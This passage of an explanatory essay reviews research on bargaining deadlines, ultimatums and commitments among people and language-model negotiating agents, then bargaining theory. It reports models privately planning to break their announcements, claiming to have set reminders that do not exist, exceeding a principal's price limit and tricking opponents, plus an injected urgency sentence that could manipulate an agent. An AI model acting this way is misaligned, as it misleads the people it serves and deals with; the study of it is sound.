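Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this generosity comes from training on human ratings, which may reward politeness at the expense of profit, but they did not test this. The two models that offered the most on average are also the smallest, so they may have misunderstood the game. Some of the models' explanations described the game as zero-sum, although both players lose if the offer fails. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that makes no sense in a game played once. Araujo and Uhlig also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

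None of these models faced a real opponent. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models play each other in an ultimatum game that allowed several turns of talk. Both sides got nothing if the responder refused the final offer or the turns ran out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned noticeably more than other models as proposer, and averaged 83.35 against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If the players were dividing 100, as is usual in this game, the deals GPT-4.1 mini accepted gave it a sixth at most on average, because any failed talks would count as zero and lower Gemini's average.

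Models also give way to opening offers, even though they can make counteroffers. Ríos and colleagues had copies of the same model negotiate a price as buyer and seller, with the seller always opening. They compared opening prices with final ones, after adjusting both for how much room the two sides had to bargain. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sellers often opened at a round figure such as 50, whatever the item had cost them. A seller can therefore get much of the advantage of an ultimatum against such a buyer without threatening to end the talks.

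### People and the last few seconds

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied negotiations with a time limit in which bargainers, unlike the proposer in a single ultimatum, could choose when to make offers. They found that agreements were heavily concentrated very close to the deadline. Gneezy and colleagues note that this concentration appeared under a wide range of conditions, while the terms of the deals varied much more. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample of civil cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

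To find out why, Gneezy and colleagues designed the reverse ultimatum game described earlier, in which a proposer must keep raising an offer or stop. A deadline gives the proposer a reason to wait until the last second.

Proposers waited, though less than a purely selfish player would. With a one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds. With a three-minute limit, 75.6% came in the last twenty seconds. With no limit, 42% came within the first forty seconds.

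The three-minute deadline made the talks longer. The last offer came 61 seconds later, on average, than when the players had unlimited time, so a need for more time to reach a deal does not explain the delay. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of that offer, which suggests that the proposers caused most of the delay. This supports theories in which parties wait for strategic reasons.

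Waiting until the last moment is also risky, and about a fifth of the games with a deadline ended without agreement. In some of these the proposer chose to stop, and in others time ran out. Time ran out far more often with the one-minute limit. Inattention probably doesn't explain many of the failures, since everyone could see a clock on the screen. But when time ran out, the proposer might have been refusing to offer more, the responder might have been refusing to accept, or one of them might have clicked too late.

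Some responders had good reason to hold out. Without a deadline, proposers stopped after only 4 of 166 refusals of 12 tokens, so a responder who refused 12 and planned to accept 13 could expect about 12.7. Holding out earned responders more until the offer reached 13, roughly half of the 25 tokens, and was a mistake from then on.

With a three-minute deadline, proposers sometimes ended the talks after a refusal of as little as 5 tokens. When there was no deadline, refusing anything under 12 had not led them to do so.

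In the experiments that Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled, time pressure usually made agreement more likely. The reverse ultimatum game may differ because its deadline both hurries the players and lets one of them make an ultimatum, and people often refuse unequal ultimatums.

Another version of the game supports that explanation. The proposer could abandon the first responder, who then got nothing, and start again with a second one. Only one of 225 games with a three-minute deadline ended without an agreement. Responders accepted 8.45 tokens on average, compared with 11.48 with only one responder. In the last five games of the two-responder version, the average fell to 7.07.

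First responders had less reason to refuse, because a proposer who could turn to somebody else would lose little if they refused. Second responders had no rival left, so they were in the same position as the only responder in the basic game, except that some of the time had already passed. They still accepted a deal in all 87 games that reached them, for an average of only 8.52 tokens.

Their incentives alone do not explain why they settled for so little. Perhaps people judge an offer partly by what others in the same situation get, and competition among first responders had lowered that standard. Only three groups of nine people played this version, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, people's willingness to refuse on principle depends on the setting as well as the offer.

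### Language models against the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, studied pairs of AI agents that, unlike Gneezy and colleagues' players, could not see the time. The agents played an employer and a job candidate who had to agree on seven issues, including salary, starting date and holidays. Each had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points.

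Some issues allowed trades that helped both sides. An early start was worth up to 4,000 points to the employer, while a late one was worth only 1,200 to the candidate. The values were reversed for holidays. Meeting halfway on both issues would give each side 2,600 points, but each would get 4,000 if the employer chose the starting date and the candidate chose the holidays.

The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate a spoken conversation, Sehgal and colleagues deducted time for every word at a rate of 150 words a minute and told the agents about this rule. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In another, every message they received also showed how many seconds were left.

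The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat, the OpenAI model used in ChatGPT in late 2025. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each figure in the table.

| Time limit | Deals when the limit was stated once | Deals with a running countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

In the talks that failed, the final offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, compared with 9,000 from their outside options, so most of these failures were probably impasses.

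The same model had almost no difficulty with a limit on the number of messages. When two agents had a total of five to nine messages, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of talks. In the five talks that failed, one agent had deliberately taken its outside option. The timed talks that stated the limit once almost always failed, even though the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough for a deal here.

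This contrast makes refusal on principle an unlikely cause, since agents that objected to the terms should also have refused them when the limit was on the number of messages. It also shows that the model could find an acceptable deal quickly. But Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact. An agent with a fixed number of messages can make each one as long as it likes, while an agent with a time limit has to consider how much time each sentence takes.

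Sehgal and colleagues also removed the charge for speaking and used shorter limits. With 30 seconds, 1% of talks succeeded when the agents were told the limit once and 84% succeeded with a countdown. With 60 seconds, the figures were 83% and 96%, and with two minutes or more nearly all talks succeeded either way. The agents seem to have negotiated at their usual pace and reached a deal if the limit was long enough.

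### What the agents failed to do

The odds that an agent accepted an offer were more than six times as high with a countdown as without one, after allowing for the time limit and the offer's value to that agent. The countdown did not make the offers more generous. First offers had a combined value to the two sides of about 20,000 points in both conditions, and final offers were also nearly equal in value. Without the countdown, agents held out for better terms when they no longer had time to get them.

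An agent might do this because it forgets the deadline, because it does not work out how much time is left, or because it knows the time but does not act on it. Sehgal and colleagues tried three other kinds of prompt to distinguish these explanations:

- **A reminder** repeated the original limit on every turn, without saying how much time remained.
- **An urgency message** told the agent on every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, but gave no number.
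- **A time-tracking instruction** told the agent to count the words so far, convert them to seconds at 2.5 words a second, subtract the result from the limit and plan accordingly.

They ran the reminder and time-tracking tests in separate batches in May 2026, each with its own comparison groups. The next table shows the percentage of talks that ended in a deal, averaged over the three time limits.

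| Model and added prompt | Limit stated once | With the added prompt | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat, reminder | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reminder | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, reminder | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat, time tracking | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, time tracking | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, time tracking | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

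The reminder helped two of the models a little and did not help GPT-5 mini, so forgetting the deadline can explain only a small part of the failures.

The urgency message worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat, most clearly with the longest limit. The agents could therefore reach deals without knowing the exact time. The result also suggests that they had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to accept. Even when both agents could see the countdown, 44% of the six-minute talks failed.

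However, the urgency message comes close to telling the agent what to do. It appeared from the first reply onwards, however much time was left, so the agent's response to it could not show whether the model can judge when a deadline is near. Outside an experiment, an opponent could also exploit an agent that settles whenever it reads that time is short, by writing the same sentence in its own messages.

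When the prompt told GPT-5.1-chat to estimate the time, its success rate rose from about 2% to 36%. The conversation already contained everything the model needed to make that estimate, so it was able to adapt to the deadline but normally did not. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did.

Tracking the time made GPT-5 mini less likely to reach a deal. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the charge for speaking, it reached a deal in 95% to 98% of talks if it was told the limit once, but in 21%, 52% and 60% at the three limits if it also had to track the time. They do not identify the cause, but the extra reasoning may have used up some of the available time, because a model's answering time also counts toward the limit.

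They also tested other models, for ten configurations in all. GPT-4.1 reached deals most often, in 45% of talks when the limit was stated once and 72% with a countdown. The countdown made a statistically clear difference in only five of the ten configurations. In a second, harder negotiation between a start-up and an animator, GPT-5.1-chat never reached a deal without a countdown and reached one in at most 5% of talks with a countdown.

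Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in fewer than 4% of talks in every configuration. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that it may have been a weak negotiator, but it also wrote very long messages. With reasoning turned off and the time limit given only once, its messages averaged 208 words, which take 83 seconds to speak. Two agents writing at that length would use up four minutes before the third message of the talk ended. GPT-5.1, a different version from the one in the main tests, wrote even longer messages and also almost never reached a deal. These agents had been told that every word used up time, so some of their failures may have come from poor use of time rather than poor bargaining.

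More reasoning could have the same effect. When told the time limit only once, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached a deal in 31% of talks with reasoning turned off and in none with it turned on. With reasoning on, it spent so long reasoning that the two agents exchanged about two messages before time ran out.

The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show how well people would do under the same conditions. People who hear a time limit once and then have no clock may also misjudge it. The sentence announcing the deadline also left out what would happen if the agents missed it. Telling them more clearly that they would lose the deal for good might have made them more careful.

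The timed tests are probably a poor guide to how a model handles deadlines it can count in steps. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it had a fixed number of turns. That is consistent with the results here, where GPT-5.1-chat also adapted well to a limit on messages.

All the models in these timed tests date from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track of time. Developers can also give an agent a clock, which none of these agents had. But GPT-5.1-chat missed most deadlines even with a countdown of the exact time left, so a clock may not be enough unless the agent also stops asking for more in time.

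## Do AI agents keep commitments and walk away when they should?

An AI agent that keeps perfect track of time may still fail to make an ultimatum work. Suppose Ann's agent announces that it will leave unless it gets 60 of the 100. Ben's agent has reason to offer 60 only if Ann's agent usually does what it announces and would really leave with only its disagreement payoff. Language models often don't do what they announce, and the evidence on whether they walk away from bad deals is mixed.

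### Announcements that agents plan to break

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would say and do. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and finally each chose its action. The announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on earnings. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted one another.

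The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games. The next table shows how often each model's action differed from its announcement when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | A game in which it seldom broke its word | A game in which it often did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
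| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

Where deviation rates were highest, agents had already planned the deviation privately in more than 90% of cases. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its deviations in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It probably changed course there after hearing what the others announced.

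An agent can break its announcement without acting selfishly. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 5 more than the cheap one to the person who eats it and adds 6 to the bill, of which that person pays only 1.2. Each diner therefore does better by ordering it, whatever the others do, but each gets 3 if all five order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99. Both models broke nearly every announcement, but only GPT-5.2 did so in a way that could exploit a trusting listener.

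When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive dish. Each time, Llama lost 1.8 and the others gained 3.2 each. The averages imply that this happened in about half of the rounds. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth, so the Llama agents gained little from seeing the others' record.

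Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to announce their actions truthfully to each other. In the first round, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their average trust rating had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still earned only 2 each because they had not learned to cooperate by ordering the cheap dish.

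Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume models from different companies attach the same meaning to an announcement. In bargaining, an agent that takes every announcement as binding will give in to any opponent that claims to have committed itself. But if it ignores all announcements, it may hold out in a game of chicken against an opponent that really has committed itself and cannot give way.

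None of the six games is a negotiation over terms. The prompts may also have encouraged deception, because they told each agent to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it intended to do and what it would say. The private plans are text that the models wrote, and may not reveal what produced their choices. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents at work would break their word. The variation between games is hard to dismiss, however, so a model's record in one kind of dispute is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

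### Promises with nothing behind them

An agent can also make a promise that nothing in its tools or setup could carry out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call such a promise empty. They give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind a user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes.

Researchers gave 293 requests, such as for reminders and return calls, to four fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their replies were failures. Most of these models' failures would mislead a user in the same way, whether the model promised something impossible or claimed to have set a reminder that did not exist. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in 4.4% of cases, mostly avoiding the problem by declining or asking a question. Even when it had a suitable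 tool, it sometimes made the promise without using it. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own, so its low figure is less certain than the others.

The requests did not involve bargaining, but negotiators make promises of the same kind. An agent that says it will withdraw an offer at noon cannot do so unless something starts it running at noon. If it says its principal will sign tomorrow, it is making a promise for someone it cannot bind. An opponent that knows how the agent works can safely ignore both statements.

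Empty promises are easier to prevent than planned deception, because a developer can compare what an agent says with what its setup allows. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, telling the smaller models when they would run, cut failures by nearly half where the models could do nothing later but had no effect where they could schedule tasks. The second, a firm instruction to use the right tool or decline, removed most failures but also made the models refuse many requests they could have met. The third, a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones, removed more failures with fewer needless refusals. The same kind of program could stop a negotiating agent from issuing an ultimatum it cannot carry out.

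### Contracts that enforce themselves

If an agent's word is unreliable, the parties can try to make it impossible to break. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with a board game for two players, Red and Blue. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour, and each player starts with plenty of chips in its own colour and none in the other's. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

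The players could promise to pay chips for some of each other's moves, but they could also break these promises. Six models, each playing a copy of itself, failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Some failures may not have been deliberate, because the player might have run out of chips.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract. One kind of contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, in a form that a computer could execute. The chips then changed hands automatically, and a player that could not pay scored zero. With a plain-language contract, the negotiation served as the contract, and another model decided at each move whether the contract applied. The next table covers boards on which each player needed two chips from the other.

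| Contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Plain language | 46% |
| Computer code | 79% |

Across all boards, the coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum, but plain-language contracts did worse than no contract. Both kinds covered about 1.3 squares per player, and each player needed two, so the players usually had to make further deals during the game. After a plain-language contract, they proposed fewer than half as many further deals as after a coded one, and they cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% after a coded one. The models seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it settled everything.

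On some boards, Red could reach the goal alone, but Blue needed help and would score nothing without it. If Red can take a shortest route, it finishes with 70 points whatever happens to Blue. If Red paid for one square for Blue, Red would lose 5 points and Blue would gain 75. Nash's solution would split the 70-point surplus equally, giving Red 105 points and Blue 35. In the experiment, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. In about half of these contracts, the two players simply promised to pay for the same number of squares.

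Red did better under a third kind of contract, in which players could promise each other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers on these boards, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average in the exchange of promises. Theory would predict this, since a party that can manage without a deal can credibly refuse to go on talking. Players who used deadlines to press the other side gained only 1.3 points when both needed help, and they typically lost points on the unequal boards. These are only associations, because Wyse and colleagues did not tell the models which tactics to use. They also ran most models only once on each board with each kind of contract, and the models all date from 2025.

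### Telling each side that the other will give way

A contract that exists only on paper can make matters worse. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about serious risks from AI, 379 of which have the structure of the game of chicken. They gave the scenarios to six models, then changed the prompts to describe arrangements that might help, such as a binding agreement or an exchange of messages.

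In chicken, collisions rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with binding agreements. The models often went straight when told that the other player would swerve. Both players often did this at once because, in each game, they were copies of the same model and received the same kind of prompt.

Going straight is the best reply to an opponent that has to swerve, so each model's choice makes sense on its own. But an agreement that really bound both sides to swerve would have prevented every collision. The prompts described the agreement as binding but left both models free to break it, so each could go straight while counting on the other to swerve. Wyse and colleagues' coded contracts avoided this problem because the transfers took place whatever the players later preferred.

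Across all six types of game in the benchmark, describing a binding agreement raised the share of socially best choices by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised it by 31. This may be because the mediator told each player what to do, while the agreement in the game of chicken drew attention to what the other player would do.

### Why an agent must be able to leave

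Suppose an agent is buying something for Ann, who will pay at most 100, and the seller would accept 60. If they split the surplus evenly, the price is 80 and the seller gains 20. The seller could instead insist on 130, which brings the seller nothing if the agent always walks away from such a price. If the agent never walks away, the seller gains 70 and Ann loses 30.

The seller earns more on average by insisting whenever the agent gives in more than 20/70 of the time, or about 29%. An agent that keeps to its limit two times out of three gives in a third of the time, so the seller would still have reason to demand more than the limit. An outside option would not protect Ann either if her agent never left to take it.

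Agents sometimes break their limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested this with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Thirteen models each negotiated a price in 1,800 episodes. The opponent was a fixed program with a hidden price limit. A language model put the program's decisions into words but did not make them. In a third of the episodes, the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so no deal could have suited both.

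Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in those 600 episodes. The other, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed to a deal in one episode (0.17%). This is strong evidence that current models can respect a limit when the other side respects its own.

This is weaker evidence that the models know when to leave. The program never accepted a price outside its own limit, and it could walk away from unacceptable offers. If neither side walked away, the talks ended when the rounds ran out. A model that never left could therefore have a perfect record, as long as it did not concede as far as the program's limit. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each model recognised that no deal was possible and ended the talks itself, and the rate varied between models. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, sometimes made offers beyond its own limit in these episodes, though none led to a deal. When the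 number of rounds is fixed, refusing until the end protects a principal as well as leaving does, but in talks with no set end, a model that only refuses could go on negotiating forever.

An agent can also leave too readily. The next table shows how some of the models did in the other 1,200 episodes, in which a deal could benefit both sides. The last row shows a simple program that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer.

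| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 39% |

GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse than the simple program because nearly half of its talks ended in impasse. In a version of the test with business costs, it walked away 66% of the time, but about a third of the deals it closed lost money, so its frequent walking away doesn't show that it could tell good deals from bad ones. The stronger models closed nearly the same number of deals and differed mainly in the terms they won.

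In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues at Yale (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. They report that frontier models accept deals that lose money and fail to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. They ran 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models played one another as buyers and sellers.

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different opponents. The program in TERMS-Bench never broke its own limit, so the model had to give up a great deal before a bad agreement was possible. Another language model may break its own limit too, which makes a bad agreement easier to reach. Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used the highest reasoning settings available. Neither study isolates these differences, so a developer would do well to test an agent against live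 opponents before trusting it to keep a limit.

Training can weaken an agent's willingness to leave. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, first on examples of negotiations and then by rewarding them for results against a strong opponent. Training on examples roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. The reward training restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains in surplus. They attribute this to rewards that did not distinguish between leaving sensibly and accepting a bad deal, and they propose an explicit penalty for breaking a limit. Without a measure of this kind, training an agent to close deals may remove the threat to leave that helps it get good terms.

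### Tough agents and impasse

An agent that can leave must still decide how hard to press, because tougher demands may bring better terms but fewer deals.

The most successful model in the Yale tournament avoided this trade-off. It opened with extreme prices, conceded gradually, and had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to price discrimination. A buyer that raises its offer in small steps can get a low price from a seller who would accept one, and still reach a deal with a seller who needs more. This kind of strategy did badly in the earlier example of a seller who could return with a lower price, because buyers waited for the discount. Its success in the tournament suggests that many of the models did not wait for better offers.

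A competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 2025 shows further drawbacks of toughness. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents, and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, the agents haggled over a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pursuit of one's own interests).

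Warm agents closed more deals, and dominant agents had more impasses. In the talks that ended in agreement, dominant agents won better terms, while warm agents earned fewer points in the contract negotiations. When failed talks were also counted, warm agents earned more than cold ones because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents still did better in the price negotiations after failures were included, but they had no significant overall advantage in the contract negotiations, where the parties could create value by trading one issue for another.

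These results may be compatible with Yale's. Vaccaro and colleagues measured how firm and forceful an agent's instructions were in general, but an agent can open with an extreme price and then compromise. Dominant agents had longer conversations, perhaps because they were less willing to compromise, and longer conversations were more likely to fail. An extreme opening may do little harm if the agent is willing to make concessions.

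An agent can also be both warm and firm. MIT Sloan describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose instructions were to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreement and claiming value. Across the competition, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant extra benefit from combining the two traits.

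The participants chose their own instructions, so the competition shows only an association with warmth. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Some agents succeeded by methods that have little to do with either trait. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that one of the agents best at claiming value tried to trick its opponents into revealing their private information. An opponent that learns an agent's limit this way can make its final offer right at that limit, and the agent's ability to leave then protects it only from a loss.

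Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if it is treated badly. An agent that cannot walk away puts its principal in much the same position, even when the principal has good alternatives.

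## Rules for ending talks and their effect on breakdown

A company can give its own agent a firm limit, but it usually can't choose the agent on the other side. Whoever sets the rules affects both sides by deciding when the talks end, who makes the last offer and what happens if nobody accepts it. Rules that prevent some breakdowns tend to cause others, or to move money from one side to the other.

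### Four rules for one sale

Suppose Ann has something to sell to Ben. Her cost of parting with it and its value to him are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each party knows only their own number. In half of all cases, Ben's value exceeds Ann's cost, so a deal could benefit both. The average surplus, which is his value minus her cost, or zero when no deal could benefit both, is 1/6 (about 0.167).

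If Ann makes a single offer under a no-retry rule, her best price is halfway between her cost and 1. With a cost of 0.2 she asks 0.6, and the sale fails whenever Ben's value is between 0.2 and 0.6. If Ben makes the offer instead, just as many deals fail, but he gets the larger share. Someone could also fix the price at 0.5 in advance and let each party say only yes or no. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that this method loses at most half of the possible surplus when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

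Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a rule under which both parties submit sealed offers. If Ben's offer is at least as high as Ann's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they do not trade. Each party has a reason to exaggerate, because its own offer moves the price. If Ann's cost is *s* and Ben's value is *b*, there is an equilibrium in which

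Ann asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4

Ben offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12

Suppose Ann's cost is 0.3, so she asks 0.45. If Ben's value is 0.6, he offers 0.483 and they trade at about 0.467. If his value is 0.5, he offers only 0.417 and they miss a deal worth 0.2. In general, they trade only if Ben's value exceeds Ann's cost by at least 1/4.

| Rule | Beneficial deals made | Surplus realised | Ann's average gain | Ben's average gain |
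|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann makes the only offer | 50% | 75% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Ben makes the only offer | 50% | 75% | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Price fixed at 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Sealed offers | 56% | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Sealed offers do best, but only if the parties play this equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each names 0.5 whenever that price would suit them, which realises 75% of the possible gains from trade. In a third, Ann always asks 1, Ben always offers 0, and they never trade.

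### Why no rule realises the whole surplus

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can realise all of the surplus in this example. Their proof covers every procedure because a program could reproduce any of them by asking each party for its private figure and then acting as that party would have acted in the talks. If a party could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by acting differently in the talks, so it is enough to consider programs to which both parties tell the truth.

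Suppose such a program made every beneficial deal. A Ben with a value of 0.70 would then trade 70% of the time, namely whenever Ann's cost was below 0.70. A Ben with a value of 0.71 could report 0.70, pay the same price and be 0.01 better off each time he traded. To keep him honest, the program must let him gain at least 0.7 × 0.01 more than the first Ben. Adding up these steps from a value of 0, where Ben must at least not lose by taking part, shows that a Ben with value *b* must expect to gain at least

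*b*²/2

This averages 1/6 over all the values he might have. By the same reasoning, Ann must also gain 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the deals create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain more generally that the parties are honest if each receives the entire gain from the deal, but that the deal creates this gain only once.

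Without a subsidy, some beneficial deals have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the deals a procedure makes must be worth at least 1/2 on average, whereas all beneficial deals together average only 1/3. The procedure therefore has to give up small deals, and it loses the least value by giving up those worth less than 1/4. This leaves 84% of the possible gains, the most that any rule can achieve here, even with extra rounds, deadlines or better negotiators.

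The result depends on doubt about whether a deal is possible. If Ann's cost were always below 0.4 and Ben's value always above 0.6, both would always accept a price of 0.5. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two private figures are related. Garratt and Pycia (2014) find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it is possible when people want the item more as they grow richer, provided their private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

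More competition also reduces the loss from missed trades. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, this loss falls with the square of the number of traders, so doubling the number cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. For routine purchases, bringing in more traders may therefore prevent more breakdowns than any change to the rules of two-party talks.

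### When both sides would gain by reopening

The sealed-offer rule reaches 84% only if the parties accept a failure as final. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 22% of cases (7 in 32), the offers reveal a deal that would benefit both parties but is worth less than 1/4. Ann can work out Ben's value from his offer, and he can work out her cost from hers, so each knows that the other would also like to reopen the talks.

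If the parties expect to reopen failed talks, however, they will no longer make the same offers. Suppose that after a failure they trade at the price halfway between the cost and the value that their offers revealed. If Ben offers as before, Ann, whose cost is 0.2, can ask 0.45, as if her cost were 0.3, instead of the 0.38 she asks in the original equilibrium. This raises her average gain from 0.167 to 0.187. Ben has a similar incentive to misstate his value, so the offers stop revealing the true figures. However the parties then bargain, they cannot get more than 84% of the possible gains from trade on average, and they may get much less.

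Keeping the offers secret would not remove the temptation. If Ann's cost were 0.2 and a program reported only that there was no deal, she would know that Ben's value was below 0.45. There would still be a 56% chance that it was above her cost.

Some parties would object even earlier. If Ann's cost is above 3/4, she knows that she can't trade under this rule, and Ben knows that he can't if his value is below 1/4. At least one of them is in this position 44% of the time and would prefer a different procedure from the start.

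A no-retry rule is therefore hard to believe if it rests only on the parties' word. It is more believable if the seller will soon sell the item to somebody else, or if she deals with many buyers who would all wait for a second offer once she made one exception. Software agents may make the problem worse, because a principal can start a new agent as soon as the old one fails.

### Fixed ends, random ends and the last offer

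A designer who wants talks to end can give each refusal a small chance of ending them, instead of setting a fixed end. Neither side then ever knows that it is making the last offer. When Ann and Ben were dividing 100 and Ann had 20 to fall back on, the right to make a single final offer was worth 80. With a 10% chance of breakdown after each refusal, the right to propose first was worth only about 4.

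A random end also softens the no-retry rule in the earlier example, in which only the buyer knew what the item was worth and the seller had no cost. Under a firm rule, the seller earned 25 on average, and 12.5 of a possible 50 was lost. If a refusal ends the talks only half of the time, she earns 20.7 and the loss falls to 10.4. If it ends them 10% of the time, she earns 12 and the loss is 6, the same as when delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, because both reduce the expected value of waiting by a tenth. By setting the chance that a refusal ends the talks, the designer can therefore choose how much of the seller's bargaining power to give up to save more deals.

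Ending talks at random is less useful against stubbornness. It removes the last moment that parties wait for but makes every other moment risky. If Ann and Ben both demand 60, the talks end by chance before either gives way about 20% of the time, as in the brinkmanship example, however small the risk at each moment. About 20% of deals also failed in the example of two sports clubs facing a fixed deadline, so the random end spreads failures out over time without making them rarer. Parties also have reason to doubt that a random end will be enforced, since both would gain by ignoring the device that had just stopped them.

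Another approach keeps the fixed end but leaves open who will make the last offer. Suppose a coin toss at the deadline decides this. Ann, with her fallback of 20, would get 100 if she won and 20 if she lost, or 60 on average. Ben would get 40 on average. Those are the shares in Nash's solution, and two parties who dislike gambles would rather agree on them beforehand than wait for the toss. This approach works only if a party that refuses an early offer can still accept less later. Fershtman and Seidmann's negotiators could not accept less after a refusal, and a similar coin toss made them wait.

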